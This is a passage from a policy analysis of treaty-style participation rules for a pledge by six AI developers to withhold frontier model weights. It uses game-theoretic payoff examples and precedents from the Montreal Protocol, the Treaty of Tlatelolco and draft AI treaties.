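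No state could therefore block the treaty for the others, and each state decided how much risk to take. The shared agency was to start work once the treaty was in force for eleven states, which answers critics' objection to a waiver for the test ban.

A developer that waived every condition would lose 1.4 in the additive example if nobody followed. A partial waiver is safer. Developer A could stop requiring F to accept but still require B, C, D and E to. If those four did the same, the five would start together and get 1.0 each.

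Copying the Tlatelolco clause exactly could bind one developer before the others, because the clause requires other states to ratify, not to be bound. Suppose developer A waives the requirement that F accept, while B, C, D and E accept without waiving anything. A's remaining conditions are met, so A has to withhold its weights, but the others can keep publishing theirs until F accepts. An AI pledge should therefore make each developer's duties depend on the others being bound at the same time.

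### A deadline after which five are enough

Drafters could require all six developers to join at first, but accept any five after a set date, such as 1 June. The Montreal Protocol's clause also had a date, but missing it would not have lowered the requirement. Under the UN Environment Programme's *Article 16*, the protocol would start on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven parties with two thirds of estimated 1986 consumption had joined by then. Otherwise, it would start ninety days after those conditions were met. The parties met the conditions, and it started on time.

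A deadline that lowers the requirement gives the last developer a reason to wait. If A to E have accepted, F can let 1 June pass and get 3.0 as an outsider instead of 1.6 as a member. The effect is the same as when five developers are willing to renegotiate without the sixth, except that F now knows this in advance from the text.

All six can reason like this, and if two of them wait, nobody gets anything. Suppose they all decide at the same moment on 1 June, each joining with the same probability. A developer does equally well by joining or refusing when that probability is about 78 percent, and each then gets 0.87 on average. At least five join about 61 percent of the time, and all six join only 23 percent of the time. Under a plain list, six self-interested developers would all accept and get 1.6 each. The deadline is useful if one developer would have refused anyway, but it can cause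 a pledge to fail when all six would otherwise have joined.

Nor should developers agree to the fallback for harms that a single release can cause, since five would lose by starting without the sixth.

### Making it costly to stay out

F joins after all if the penalty for staying outside is more than 1.4. That threshold is the same however many others have joined, because an outsider that joins always gives up 2 and gets 0.6 from its own restraint. The penalty therefore has to take away more than 70 percent of what the developer saves by continuing to publish. With a penalty that large, even a pledge that starts with four members should grow to six.

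Rhode Island shows how such pressure can work once an agreement has started without everyone. Payne recounts in *Rogue Island* that the state's legislature rejected eleven attempts to ratify the Constitution between September 1787 and January 1790. The state's merchants feared that Congress would treat Rhode Island as a foreign country for import taxes, a step Congress twice postponed. On 18 May 1790 the Senate passed a bill to ban trade with the state. Eleven days later a Rhode Island convention ratified the Constitution by 34 votes to 32, a margin so small that the threat may well have decided the result.

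The Montreal Protocol included trade measures from the beginning. The 1987 version of UNEP's *Article 4* required each party to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of entry into force. Within three years the parties had to list products containing the chemicals, and those that did not object had to ban imports of the listed products from non-parties too. Within five years they had to decide whether they could restrict imports of products made with the chemicals but not containing them. The amended Article 4 also bans exports to non-parties, with the first bans starting in 1993.

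Paragraph 8 allowed an exception for a country outside the protocol if the parties found that it fully complied with the rules. A country could therefore avoid the penalty by cutting its use of the chemicals, even if it never joined. The protocol's parent convention now has 198 parties, which IISD's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) describes as universal ratification. The trade measures were not the only reason for this, since members also helped pay for poorer countries' phase-outs.

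For AI, the most effective penalty would probably be to restrict an outsider's access to chips, which a developer needs to produce any weights it might publish. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, notes that Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC makes them, and only ASML supplies TSMC's machines. None of these companies is on the draft list of open-weight developers, and Nvidia has campaigned for open weights, so governments would probably have to impose the restriction.

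Cloud companies could refuse to rent an outsider the computing power to train its next model. Amazon and Alibaba, both on the draft list, have large cloud businesses, but the outsider could turn to any provider that had not joined. A refusal would barely affect Meta, which has its own data centres. Governments could also bar an outsider's paid services from public contracts or whole markets. This would hurt a company that publishes weights to attract paying customers abroad, but not one that sells mainly at home.

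A penalty can also hurt the members. Each gains 0.6 if F joins, so none has reason to give up more than 0.6 worth of business to bring F in. If members gain by shutting out a competitor, the threat is more credible, but the group also looks more like a cartel. An exception like paragraph 8 would help by exempting any developer that withheld its frontier weights, whether or not it had signed.

### Staged duties

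Drafters can also let easy duties start early and keep the strict condition for the hard ones. Suppose that from the day a developer accepts, it must give sixty days' notice before publishing frontier weights, and that it loses 0.1 by doing so. It must withhold the weights only when all six have accepted. An early signer then risks losing 0.1 instead of 2, and a holdout can block only the duty to withhold.

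MIRI describes a similar sequence for the United States and China. They would first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, and each would track chips at home. Next they would open secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs. They would negotiate limits on training and test ways to verify them only after these steps, and other countries would join later.

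The early stages can be useful by themselves. Sixty days' notice would give defenders time to fix software before a model came out. But the last stage may never start. The test ban treaty's monitoring system has operated for years, although the treaty has not entered into force. Developers that dislike the full pledge may also point to the notice period as proof that they have done enough.

### Removing a name

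A list could come with a rule for removing developers. For example, after a year, four developers that had accepted could vote to remove one that had not. Only developers that had accepted could vote, which would give companies a reason to join early.

In the additive example, this brings back free-riding, because members who can remove F are in the same position as members willing to sign a new pledge without F. F stays out, and E does too if the rule allows a second removal. Allowing only one removal would keep at least five developers in.

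Removal makes more sense for a developer that is no longer important to the pledge. Members could vote to remove a company only if a neutral evaluator had found that its best model was more than a year behind, or if it had stopped developing models. This would prevent a weak developer from holding up the rest without giving a strong one a way out. If a strong developer refused to join, the pledge would still not take effect, as under an ordinary list.

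### A right to leave when an outsider publishes

Some of the risk comes after the pledge takes effect, when a developer outside it may release a comparable model. General exit clauses are a slow way to respond. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's clause requires three months' notice, which is nearly as long as the best open model lags behind the closed frontier.

If the 2 that a developer loses through restraint represents a year's business, each member loses another 0.5 during a three-month notice period once an outsider's release has destroyed the benefit. The loss is 2.0 for a twelve-month period and about 0.16 for a thirty-day period.

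Tlatelolco has a more specific clause that lets a state ask to suspend the treaty for itself if a new nuclear power appears after the treaty has entered into force for the whole region. The state must never have waived the condition about nuclear powers, and the suspension lasts until the new power accepts the protocol. An AI pledge could let members suspend their promise to withhold models when an outsider publishes a frontier model, but only for models no more capable than the outsider's.

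This would do little damage if one release is enough to cause the harm, because the outsider's model has already made that misuse possible. It is worse for harms that grow with each release, since five members might respond to one release with five more. Once members have published their models, the suspension can't really end, even if the outsider later joins. The drafters would also have to exclude releases by a member's subsidiary or by a company the member had secretly helped, so that a member couldn't trigger the suspension itself.

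### What draft AI treaties provide

The published drafts of AI treaties would bind states and go much further than a pledge on weights. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on AI systems above a limit on training compute. Its Article XIII opens the treaty to all states, requires ratification and sets a sixty-day wait before entry into force.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published by MIRI in November 2025, proposes postponing superintelligence, potentially for decades. MIRI's summary covers fifteen articles and describes none of them as setting a condition for entry into force. The draft is an agreement between the United States and China that other countries would join later, so it works much like a list naming those two parties. Each would also keep a veto afterwards,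 because the agreement's governing council decides by unanimous consent.

MIRI starts with these two because they lead in AI by a substantial margin. A pair of developers would find it harder to start alone. In the additive example, two members acting alone would each lose 0.8, while the other four would each gain 1.2.

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, relies heavily on penalties. Countries outside the treaty would need supervision to own or operate AI chips that might lead to superintelligence. If they tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, use force. A state that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and remove or disable its large chip clusters. Such measures might make a participation condition less important, since outsiders would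 gain little by staying out. But only a very powerful group of states could enforce them, so drafters would still have to decide which states must join first. A group of AI companies could not use most of these measures.

### The rules compared

The table applies the rules to six developers. A veto means one company alone can stop the full pledge from starting. The last column covers only these six, since any rule leaves a risk from developers outside the group.

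| Rule | Least coverage at the start | Vetoes | Risk of restraining oneself in vain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six by name | Six developers | Six | None at the start |
| A and B by name, plus any two | Four, including A and B | Two | High if one release is enough; otherwise two rivals may gain |
| Any five | Five | None | The missing developer may be the most important |
| 70 percent share | Three, with 70 percent of the measure | One at first, more after a refusal | Up to 30 percent stays outside, and the measure may miss the danger |
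| All six, with waivers | Whoever chooses to start | None | Each developer chooses its own; high if it waives everything |
| All six, then any five after a deadline | Five | Six before the deadline, none after | One developer has reason to wait |
| Any four, with a penalty above 1.4 for outsiders | Four, probably rising to six | None | Low for additive harms if the penalty works |
| Staged duties | Every signer for notice, six for withholding | Six, on the last stage only | Very small before the last stage |
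| All six, with one removal by vote | Five | None if four members agree to the removal | The removed developer can go on publishing |
| All six, with a right to suspend | Six | Six | Mostly limited to the notice period after a release |
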